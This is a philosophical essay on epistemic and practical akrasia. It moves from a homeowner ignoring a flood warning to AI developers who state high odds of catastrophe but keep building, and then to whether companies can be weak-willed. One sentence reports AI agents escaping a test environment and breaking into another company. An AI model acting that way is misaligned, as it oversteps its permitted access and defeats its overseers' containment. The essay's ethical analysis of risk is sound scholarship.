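Radoilska has also questioned the usual assumption that akratic people fully understand what they are doing wrong. She argues that they typically rationalise each lapse as a sensible choice in poor conditions, and pay too much attention to evidence that they wouldn't succeed anyway. Marian might say that she can't think about barriers in a year when the roof is leaking, or that she would never get one up in time. If Radoilska is right, practical akrasia often involves bad reasoning about evidence and is hard to distinguish from a sincere belief that acting would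 be useless. One clue is whether Marian is equally pessimistic about other people's chances. If she urges her neighbour to get a barrier for an identical house, she probably doesn't think that barriers are useless.

### Automatic responses and partial belief

Many visitors to the Grand Canyon tremble and cling to the sides when they walk out on a glass platform that extends 70 feet beyond the rim, although they wouldn't step onto it unless they believed it would hold them. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, explains this by proposing *alief*, an automatic combination of an impression, a feeling and an impulse to act, which a person's surroundings can trigger whatever the person believes. The visitor believes that the platform is safe, but her alief is something like "Long way down. Get off!" Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, and as she thanked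 him she rummaged in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

Gendler argues that these people are not uncertain, forgetful or deceiving themselves. A visitor who reaches the middle of the platform doesn't think she has survived a gamble, and Gendler was explaining that she had no wallet while she was looking for it.

Gendler's cases mostly involve alarm about something safe, but the same mechanism could produce calm about something dangerous. A familiar kitchen and a quiet river might keep Marian calm even if she fully believes the report. Her calm wouldn't make her akratic, because feeling calm isn't an intentional action, but it would make doing nothing easier. If Gendler is right, a line on the kitchen wall at the height of the expected flood could help her act, even though she would learn nothing from it. Similarly, Gendler says that setting her watch five minutes fast makes her hurry,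 even though she knows the real time.

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, replies that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, people who hesitate to eat good fudge shaped like dog faeces might simply want to avoid feeling disgusted. Marian's calm is harder to explain this way unless she doesn't fully believe the report.

Warnings are also less effective for people who have already taken a risk without coming to harm, according to experimental evidence described in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. Suppose Marian's house has a 5 per cent chance of flooding each year, and she has lived there for twelve years without a flood. The chance of twelve dry years was 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, so those years give her little reason to doubt the report. If she knows this and still can't bring herself to believe that the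 house will flood, she is epistemically akratic.

There may be no definite answer to whether Marian believes the conclusion. Eric Schwitzgebel describes "in-between" beliefs, where a person is "not quite accurately describable as believing" something, nor as failing to believe it (quoted by Gendler). His examples include gradual forgetting, not thinking things through, and attitudes that vary with mood and situation. Marian might talk knowledgeably about flood levels with the hydrologist but never think of them when planning a new kitchen. Calling her practically akratic would then overstate her belief, and calling her omissively akratic would understate it.

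*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further. It rejects the view that what people sincerely affirm settles what they believe, and recommends an account based on action. On that account, Marian's planning would count heavily against what she says. This is helpful as long as the account covers everything she does, not only the missing barrier.

### Acting without believing

Marian doesn't have to decide what she believes before she acts. Suppose a flood would cost her £1,000, the chance of one this year is 5 per cent, and she can hire a barrier for the year for £20. Without the barrier, her expected loss is 0.05 × £1,000 = £50. If the barrier removes the risk, it is well worth £20, even though she rightly thinks the house will probably stay dry. It would be worth hiring at any probability above 2 per cent, since 0.02 × £1,000 = £20.

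The answer depends on how well the barrier works. If it stopped only half of all floods, it would save her £25 on average and still be worth hiring. If it stopped one in five, it would save her £10, and she would be right not to hire it. Someone who does nothing because she thinks the precaution is nearly useless may therefore be reasoning correctly.

It is easy to delay because, on the same figures, a day without the barrier costs Marian only about 14 pence in expected losses, less than most people would pay to avoid a dull telephone call. Over a year, she loses an expected £50 to avoid one call and a £20 charge.

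Many people neglect unlikely dangers. The review *High impact low probability events* reports that homeowners in flood-prone places often don't buy insurance. The philosopher Huw Price calls it a basic principle of risk management to watch for ways that things could go badly wrong, even if they seem unlikely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies this principle to public decisions, and its published version adds that people should be suspicious of themselves if they start to disrespect an expert because they dislike her message.

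Some official systems make it hard to act on a probability. In *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, Da Costa (2026) describes how he and his colleagues reconstructed the forecasts and official responses before the July 2021 floods in Luxembourg, the country's most damaging disaster on record. Forecasters can often see days ahead that a flood is becoming more likely, but many warning systems don't allow evacuations or road closures until conditions cross a formal threshold. Da Costa points out that preventive action usually does the most good early, when forecasts are least certain. An official in such a system may fully accept the forecast and still not act, because the rules require something close to certainty.

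### Can high stakes change what one may believe?

So far the stakes have affected only what Marian should do. In *Akrasia and Epistemic Impurism*, James Fritz argues that they can also affect what it is rational to believe. He defends *impurism*, the view that something can affect whether a belief is rational without changing how likely it is to be true.

In his main example, Naomi's boss gives her a package to post on a Friday afternoon. She is 95 per cent confident that it contains cough suppressant, which nobody needs soon. There is a 5 per cent chance that it contains life-saving medicine, in which case five people will die unless she posts it today. She has no way of checking. The queue at the post office is long, and if she waits she will break a promise to be on time for a dinner party. In fact the package contains cough suppressant.

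Fritz distinguishes what Naomi *objectively* ought to do, given all the facts, from what she *rationally* ought to do, given what she has to go on. Because the package contains cough suppressant, she objectively ought to go to the party. He then considers three claims:

1. Naomi rationally ought to wait at the post office.
2. Rationality requires her to believe that she objectively ought to go straight to the party.
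3. Rationality doesn't require her to be akratic.

Each claim looks plausible by itself. An expected 0.25 deaths (0.05 × 5) matters more than arriving late at dinner, and we can suppose that Naomi's evidence would normally be enough for belief. But if claims 1 and 2 are both true, she must stand in the queue while believing that she objectively ought to be on her way to the party. Fritz counts this as akrasia, so claim 3 would be false.

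His solution is to reject claim 2. He thinks evidence that would normally be good enough isn't when lives are at stake, so Naomi isn't required to believe she should go to the party. The same probably applies to her belief about what is in the package, since everything depends on it. Because the lives at risk are other people's, moral considerations help determine what it is rational for her to believe, which philosophers call *moral encroachment*.

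Purists, who think that only considerations relevant to truth can affect whether a belief is rational, might answer that 95 per cent confidence is never enough to require belief. Fritz replies that the same problem arises if Naomi is more confident and more lives are at risk. Purists could say instead that only complete certainty requires belief, but then rationality might not require people to believe even that Madrid isn't the capital of Australia.

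A better reply is that Naomi isn't akratic, because she judges that waiting is the right choice given the risk, and she waits. Fritz compares her with Wayne, who believes that he objectively ought to go to the gym but stays at home out of laziness. Wayne is clearly akratic, though he may not be certain either. Fritz asks why acting against a belief about what one objectively ought to do should be a fault in Wayne but not in Naomi. He concedes that a purist can consistently treat them differently, and claims only that doing so has a drawback.

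This drawback seems minor. Fritz himself accepts that people can rationally do what they know isn't objectively best. In one case he accepts, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. If the rescuers block the right shaft against floodwater, they save all ten, but if they block the wrong one, all ten die. If they block neither, one miner dies. They should block neither, although they know that blocking the right shaft would be better. Fritz says this isn't akratic because the rescuers' belief doesn't settle which shaft to block, whereas Naomi's belief settles what she should do. But her belief settles that only if she ignores the 5 per cent chance that she is wrong.

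His view also has the odd consequence that the price of a barrier affects what Marian may believe about the river. If she believes that her house will stay dry this year, she must also think that hiring the barrier will be a waste of £20. If it is akratic to hire it anyway, she can't rationally hire it and keep her belief. But if the barrier cost £60, she would have no reason to hire it and could keep believing that the house will stay dry. Some impurists may accept this, but it is easier to accept that people can take precautions against things they don't believe will happen. On either view Marian should hire the barrier at £20, and the dispute is about whether she may also believe outright that she won't need it.

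### Reluctance to warn other people

People who take an unlikely danger seriously may still keep quiet about it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) examined this reluctance in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5 per cent chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, millions would die. If society bought the vaccine and the virus didn't emerge, it would have wasted the money.

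The researchers told half of the participants that their names would be public if they gave the warning, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average willingness to warn was 4.56 when named and 5.25 when anonymous. Their average concern about blame was 4.12 when named and 2.90 when anonymous.

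In another study, participants imagined warning about a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same, but they were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely.

These decisions were imagined, with no real reputations at risk, and even the named participants leaned slightly towards giving the warning. But the fear of blame is reasonable. An expert who warns of ten independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them happen, even if every estimate is right. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, consider a warning less justified if the harm doesn't occur. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum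 post, recommends asking instead what probability was reasonable and whether it was high enough to justify precautions. People giving warnings can help by stating the probability, since participants blamed them less when they did.

An expert who keeps quiet to protect her career is practically akratic if she judges that speaking up would be best, all things considered, but loses her nerve. If she has decided that her reputation matters more to her than the danger to other people, she isn't akratic, because she is accepting a risk for another aim, even if that aim is selfish. Asking people how likely they are to warn others doesn't distinguish the two cases, and anonymity would make it easier to speak in both.

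### Is ignorance culpable only when it comes from akrasia?

Suppose now that Marian threw the hydrologist's letter away unopened because she took it for an advertisement. The river floods and ruins her lodger's belongings. She didn't know about the danger, but the lodger may feel that she should have known. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, have argued that blame in such cases depends on akrasia. The argument runs roughly as follows:

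1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from something earlier for which she is to blame, such as throwing away the letter.
3. If she didn't realise that this earlier act was wrong, she acted from ignorance again, and the same question arises about that.
4. Therefore blame must eventually trace back to something that she did while knowing that she shouldn't.

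The akrasia at the end of this chain is practical, as when someone throws away a letter that she thinks she ought to read.

Neil Levy defends the same requirement by appealing to what we can reasonably expect of people. As *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* (2014) explains, he argues that only an akratic person could rationally have done what we expected of her. If Marian took the letter for an advertisement, she had no reason, from her own point of view, to open it. But if she threw it away even though she thought she ought to open it, she could have done what we expected by following her own judgement.

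*On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia* rejects this argument because a person can have the relevant rational capacity without being akratic. For example, Marian might know that the council has been studying the river and that it sends its findings in plain white envelopes. She could easily have worked out from that that she should open this one, but the thought never occurred to her, so she wasn't acting against her own judgement. The paper also objects to the view, which Levy's argument relies on, that what is rational for a person depends on her own perspective.

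The objection about capacity is convincing. Under Levy's requirement, Marian would be excused if she never thought about whether to open her post, but could be blamed if she recognised that she ought to open it and failed to make herself do so. The requirement would also make blame very hard to justify in practice, because the lodger would have to show what she was thinking as she stood over the bin.

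## Do individuals who accept warnings about advanced AI act against their judgement?

Some of the people building advanced AI say it could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, estimated the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, collect such remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

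These people seem to resemble Marian, who called the flood report convincing but never got a barrier. Philosophers don't appear to have explained such conduct as epistemic akrasia, and public remarks are weak evidence of what anyone believes, so any diagnosis is tentative. But most of what these people have said fits an explanation in which they aren't akratic.

### What the builders say they believe

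In the same interview, Amodei gave a 75 to 90 per cent chance that everything would go fine. If he thinks his evidence supports a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and his confidence matches that, his belief agrees with his judgement. He would be practically akratic only if he judged that he ought to stop building AI and carried on anyway.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. When a colleague resigned in protest in September 2026, Hubinger agreed with him that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence,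 meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found such responses more shocking than the resignation. They are shocking, but Hubinger is acting on the warning, because his job is to reduce the danger he describes.

Soares and Yudkowsky also compare AI researchers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The lower end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that. They think people in AI have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers, much as anaesthetists once grew used to patients dying. For more than two decades, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 patients, and anaesthetists treated these deaths as unavoidable until simple monitoring measures cut the rate about a hundredfold. If the same thing has happened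 in AI, the builders aren't akratic, because they are meeting their own standard for acceptable risk, even though it is a bad one.

### Reasons for carrying on

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in an online discussion that he thinks his work reduces existential risk on balance, but sees "around a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake". These two claims can both be true. If his work has a 75% chance of reducing the risk and a 25% chance of increasing it, it reduces the risk on average as long as the possible increase is less than three times the possible reduction. He described the bad outcome as "immensely harmful", so the increase could easily be larger than that. But he thinks his work reduces the risk overall, so he is doing what he judges best.

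His judgement may still be biased. Marian's pessimism about barriers looked like an excuse if she recommended one to her neighbour. Similarly, this employee thinks that the same kind of work is probably quite bad for the world when people do it at other AI companies. He may have good reason to make an exception for Anthropic, but someone who wanted to keep his job would make the same exception. Other people in the discussion objected that AI workers have mostly heard the arguments about extinction and can't plead ignorance. He conceded that negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many of them. That would be a serious fault, but it isn't akrasia, because people who avoid judging the evidence haven't formed a judgement to act against.

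Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, gave two reasons in 2025 for building it himself. He had come to think that staying out would be useless because "it's happening whether I do it or not". He also accepted the risk for the sake of witnessing the result, saying that even if it was bad for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives a general version of both reasons. A person can lose little by adding to the risk compared with what they gain, even if they care unusually much about humanity's future, and their restraint makes less difference if others will do the work anyway. Suppose a researcher's project raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. She adds very little to her own risk of dying, but with eight billion people alive,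 the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Whether she should take the job depends on how much those lives matter to her, and she can get that badly wrong without being akratic.

A few people don't accept that human extinction would be a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Like Aristotle's profligate, he rejects the standard that other people think he is failing to meet.

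### Do they mean what they say?

Soares and Yudkowsky think incentives explain only part of the builders' behaviour. They also blame wishful optimism, and suspect that some engineers and executives "don't really quite believe what they're saying". Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Soares and Yudkowsky hear no grief or horror in this remark, and call this a "missing mood", a phrase they borrow from the economist Bryan Caplan.

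They suggest two ways someone could say such a thing without believing it. He might find the arguments compelling in the abstract but not really expect anyone to die. If he judges that the evidence is good enough for belief, he is omissively akratic. Or he might call AI dangerous to sound visionary and to stop his friends from thinking him stupid. In that case he is more like Aristotle's beginners, who string together phrases they don't yet understand, and he may not have judged the evidence.

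A missing mood is weak evidence for either of these. Gendler's visitors to the Grand Canyon were terrified of a platform they believed was safe, so people can presumably also be calm about something they believe is dangerous. Most people know they will die but seldom feel afraid. We would learn more from knowing what Altman was planning for at the time, and whether he would have been surprised if AI had turned out to be harmless.

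### Carlsmith on fear that people can foresee

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, wrote about his own missing mood in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had taken the arguments seriously for years and had made them himself, but they felt abstract. When he asked a colleague how to picture an AI killing people, the colleague answered "whirling knives". Then he tried a new generation of language models and felt much more worried, although he had expected models to improve quickly. Around that time, he had a nightmare in which a new AI system sent everyone in a room an impossibly well-informed personal message, and he thought, "it's just like they said".

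Carlsmith argues that if people can foresee such a reaction and think it will be reasonable, they should allow for it now. His example uses GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model:

1. A person is 80 per cent confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart".
2. If she met such a model, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent. If GPT-6 disappointed her, she would put it at 10 per cent.
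3. Her overall confidence in a catastrophe should therefore be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.
4. But from a distance she can't imagine the frightening model vividly, so she guesses 20 per cent for that case instead of 50. This gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

This mistake could cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She agrees to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening, expecting that it will be worth $20 to her by then. GPT-6 does turn out to be frightening, but the ticket is now worth $50 to her, and she has to sell it for $30.

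A person can rationally foresee which way her confidence will probably move. Someone who is 99 per cent sure who won an election will probably become slightly more confident when she opens the newspaper, but there is a small chance that her confidence will collapse. She can't rationally expect her confidence to be higher *on average*. So she should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her credence will grow *x* times larger. If her credence is 5 per cent now, and she thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that it will later be 10 per cent or above, those cases alone bring the average above 5 per cent.

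Carlsmith takes another example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You should expect not to see the sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10 per cent. Similarly, people who think that AI is probably safe can expect to become more worried as powerful systems get closer, but they can't expect their estimate of the risk to jump to 50 per cent.

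The argument works only if the later reaction is more trustworthy than the present one. Carlsmith accepts that people with a fear of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today just because they know they will feel afraid on board. He trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more of it. A reader of the essay added that repeatedly revising a forecast in one direction needn't be irrational when the thing being forecast changes slowly, and cited economics research on interest rates. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, says that the speed of progress has surprised her "again and again" however often she updates her predictions. It is therefore hard to tell whether she is correcting herself too little each time or learning about something that keeps changing.

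The person who arrives at 18 per cent is miscalibrated, but her confidence matches what she thinks her evidence supports. Carlsmith made a similar error. He published a 5 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65 per cent estimate that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. This implied that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.65). He realised that he would be more frightened than that, and concluded that his 5 per cent estimate was too low. If he had been akratic, he would have accepted the correction but remained 5 per cent confident.

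His gut doubts are a better candidate for akrasia. At first he thought that these doubts might be a reason to make his considered view more sceptical, so the two weren't clearly in conflict. He later decided that the doubts deserved less weight. If he still had a gut expectation that everything would stay normal, and this expectation was a belief, then he believed something that he judged the evidence didn't support. But it may only have been an alief. One way to tell would be to offer him the ticket deal after he had done the sum. If he still agreed to sell for $30, the mismatch with his judgement would go beyond his feelings.

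A person's confidence may instead rise and fall with her mood. Another reader of the essay calculated the highest probability a rational person could give to her own confidence going from 20 per cent to 30 and back ten times. Each rise can be at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths, so the probability of all ten round trips is at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or less than half a per cent. Someone who expects to alternate between alarm and calm all year therefore isn't just responding to evidence. She is akratic in her calm weeks only if she still judges then that the evidence supports the higher figure.

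Altman may have had an experience like Carlsmith's. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a decade earlier, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Perhaps he believed this all along and only now felt it, but the breach was also new evidence, which can reasonably lead a person to take a danger more seriously.

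### The employees' letter

A week after that disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development.

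The letter doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". So a person who signed the letter and went back to work wasn't acting against it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented beside his signature that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

Other comments sound more like akrasia. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a copy of the comments saved the day the letter appeared. In it, David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, said he was "quite afraid of all paths" without a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called what the industry is doing "an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international governance. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote elsewhere that he used to wish big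 improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder.

On Davidson's definition, though, a practically akratic person must believe the better option is open to her. None of these people can make the whole industry stop. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." They can resign, but none of them says resigning would be better.

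Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would slow down alone if that reduced the risk at all. So if she keeps going, she must either think her restraint would do no good, perhaps because a less careful rival would take her place, or also want something else, such as money or winning the race. Axios's explanation covers both motives, and she isn't akratic in either case, though she could be wrong about the rival and her other motives may be selfish.

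Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that fear of rivals is the real motive. They say that engineers now cite competition from China but didn't when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least suggest an international treaty. The letter comes close to suggesting one, which counts in favour of its signatories. Soares still thinks it understates the danger. It says that a better future "is not guaranteed", while he says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or more than 90. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replies that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing about how bad the risks are. This attracted more signatures, but we can infer little from a signature about what the person believes.

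Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google and DeepMind's. The employees who didn't sign were not necessarily unconcerned or akratic. Some may not have seen the letter in time, and some may have thought it a bad idea. Others may have feared for their careers, as participants did in Caviola and colleagues' experiments on warnings. The letter's organisers did allow anonymous signatures, however, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's copy signed that way.

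Signatures show what people did, but not how worried they were. A survey could find likely cases of akrasia by asking the same employees how likely they think a catastrophe is, how likely they think their evidence makes it, what they think they ought to do, and what they have done. A gap between the first two answers would suggest epistemic akrasia, and a gap between the last two would suggest practical akrasia.

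### Resigning

Jacob Coxon signed the letter while working at Anthropic and resigned in September. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He left two months before he would have gained full rights to his Anthropic shares (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Giving up money is much better evidence of what someone believes than a remark in an interview. If Coxon had already decided in July that he ought to leave, but stayed because he dreaded arguing with his manager, he showed practical akrasia for a few weeks. He may equally have spent those weeks making up his mind.

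According to The Next Web, Coxon argues that his former colleagues see the hazards clearly and continue because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He doesn't accuse them of acting against their own judgement. But his departure shows that leaving is possible, so people who share his fears and stay need a reason to think staying is better. Hubinger can say that somebody has to work on alignment, but that reason is less convincing for someone whose job is to make the models more capable.

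### A reader who thought they should be more worried

Coxon's post announcing his resignation had over 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI, complained that the post left out the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" Many readers who accept such a warning may do nothing because they can't think of anything useful to do.

An essayist in The Point described this position in 2023, and may also have been epistemically akratic. A friend who worked on AI risk had told the essayist that the chance of human extinction within a decade was roughly 10 per cent. The essayist wrote, "I find it hard to believe that AI poses a serious threat", and attributed this partly to wishful thinking and partly to dislike of the people who worry about AI. But the friend knew far more about the subject, had often been right before, and didn't seem to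 share those people's biases, so the essayist concluded, "I ought to believe that there's a higher chance of disaster".

If the essayist's confidence then stayed where it was, this was a clear case of epistemic akrasia, because the essayist had weighed the evidence, judged that it called for more confidence, and identified the biases that stood in the way. It isn't clear from the essay whether this happened. The next paragraph begins by *supposing* that there is a real chance of extinction, which people can do without believing it. But "hard to believe" may describe a feeling, and the essayist's confidence may have risen during the writing. An estimate from before the friend's call and another from a month later would help to show whether it did.

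The essayist then asked what a single person could do, found no answer, and went for a run. The essayist wrote that people at least know how they can help with climate change. Going for a run wasn't practically akratic, because the essayist hadn't judged that anything else would be better.

### Sceptics and people who are too certain

People who ignore the warnings aren't akratic if they think the evidence for them is poor. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that predictions of imminent human-level AI rest on stories, on models full of guesses, and on tests of a narrow range of tasks. The post calls for high-quality studies, confirmed by other studies, before anyone takes drastic action, but supports cheap preparation for AI threats as part of general emergency planning. A reader replied that doing nothing is also a decision, and that people have to make it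 with whatever evidence they have. The reader has a good point, since Marian's £20 barrier was worth hiring at any chance of a flood above 2 per cent. But even if the author's standard for how much evidence action requires is mistaken, the author follows it consistently.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that when machine learning researchers don't act, it is less because they are confident that AI will go well than because they assume, without saying so, that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. A researcher who has never examined that assumption has not formed a judgement that her conduct could contradict. If she examined it, decided that a 10 per cent chance of disaster was enough to justify changing her work, and then didn't change it, she would be practically akratic.

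A worried person can also be mistaken for an akratic one. A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence calls the arguments about superintelligence "speculative", although its author is very concerned about extinction. The author explains that science, like a court, excludes some good evidence to reach conclusions that everyone can accept, so calling the arguments speculative doesn't mean admitting that the evidence fails to support the concern. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. He could reasonably have been confident long before science as an institution was. The author is using two standards, much as Chitra did when she expected her sandwich to nourish her.

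Carlsmith's limits apply to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99 per cent. Few people can justifiably be that certain about the future of a new technology. If she thinks her evidence justifies that certainty, she is overconfident but not akratic. She is akratic if she judges that the evidence supports a figure of about 10 per cent and is still convinced that everyone will die. Like Matt on his plane, she may be frightened rather than convinced, and her plans for later years would help to show which.

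The essayist's friend was considering not saving for retirement. He estimated a 90 per cent chance that humanity would survive the decade, and a 10 per cent chance of being dead is a poor reason to stop saving. He may have had better reasons, such as expecting AI to make money worthless or wanting to spend everything he had on preventing a disaster. But if he stopped saving because he expected to be dead, he believed in the catastrophe more firmly than he thought his evidence justified.

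## Are institutions akratic about warnings on advanced AI?

Aristotle compared an akratic person to a city that passes good laws and doesn't apply them. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, argues that organisations can themselves be weak-willed. AI companies are an obvious place to look for this, because several have published rules about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The best candidate is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, though it seems to have changed its view of what it ought to do. Most of what other companies and governments have done can also be explained without akrasia.

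### How a group could be akratic

An organisation is a *group agent* if it forms judgements and acts on them in ways that don't reduce to those of any one member. Hernandez Flowerman notes that such groups, including companies, universities and committees, seem to persist even if all their members change. A promise that Anthropic made in 2023 would still be Anthropic's promise even if everyone who worked on it had left.

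Philip Pettit set out what akrasia would mean for such a group in *Akrasia, collective and individual* (2003). He counts any agent as akratic if it meets three conditions:

- It has beliefs, intentions or other attitudes that require a certain response.
- Circumstances are normal, and the response is feasible.
- It fails to respond in that way.

This is broader than Davidson's definition, because the agent needn't judge that the response would be best. The requirement of normal circumstances excludes, for example, ineradicable compulsions and outside forces of intimidation or temptation that mesmerise the agent. Competition doesn't give an AI company this defence if its board can take advice, compare its options and vote, because such a board isn't mesmerised, even if its rivals frighten it.

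Pettit denies that a mere collection of people can be akratic. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he argues that a group with avowed purposes has to make consistent decisions, even when its members' opinions don't combine into a consistent view. Akrasia in a group is then a kind of constitutional disorder, in which the group is less unified than it claims to be.

An institution can be akratic even if its members aren't. Silver explains that Pettit thinks virtuous members can make a group akratic, for example when employees refuse to carry out a decision they believe is harmful.

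### Three votes on a dangerous model

Suppose the three directors of an AI company vote on whether their new model is dangerous, whether danger requires a pause, and whether to pause.

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Does danger require a pause? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

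Each director is consistent. Omar thinks the company can manage the danger by restricting who uses the model, and Lena thinks the model is safe. But the board accepts each premise by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion by the same margin. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*, and it generalises a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

The pattern isn't especially rare. If each director tossed a coin for each of the first two questions and then answered the third consistently, it would appear in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. On a very large board it would appear about a quarter of the time. Both premises would pass that often, and the conclusion would almost always fail because only about a quarter of the directors would accept both premises.

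The board can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows, or by voting only on the conclusion. Pettit, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), says that deciding by the premises makes a group somewhat less responsive to its members, while deciding by the conclusion gives up collective rationality. With the same three directors, the company would therefore pause under one procedure and carry on under the other. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit used cases like this to argue that a group's judgements are not simply its members' judgements added together.

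Whether the company is akratic also depends on the procedure. If the board votes only on the conclusion, the company isn't akratic, because two directors think it shouldn't pause and it doesn't. The company hasn't judged that the model is dangerous, even though two directors have. If the board votes on all three questions and lets the results stand, the company holds three judgements that can't all be true. This is irrational, but it isn't practical akrasia in Davidson's sense, because the board has explicitly rejected the judgement that the company should pause.

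Akrasia is clearest when the board decides by its votes on the premises, because the company has then judged that it should pause. Suppose Omar and Lena, who oversee the training team, quietly let training continue because each thinks a pause would be a mistake. The company is then acting against its own judgement, although neither Omar nor Lena is acting against theirs. This could easily happen if the votes came months apart. The board might adopt a rule in January that danger requires a pause, find in June that a model is dangerous, and balk at pausing in July.

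Silver doubts that even this is weakness of will, because employees who follow their own motives may have gone rogue. He also thinks the case is too narrow, because many of the people who carry out a company's decisions have no vote on them and don't know exactly what its policies require. In his own example, a furniture company adopts a mission statement that makes diversity one of its highest priorities. Seven years later, an audit finds it less diverse in hiring and promotion than 90 per cent of comparable firms. The managers have gone on hiring as they always did, and nobody has made them stop. Silver thinks corporate weakness usually comes from this kind of habit.

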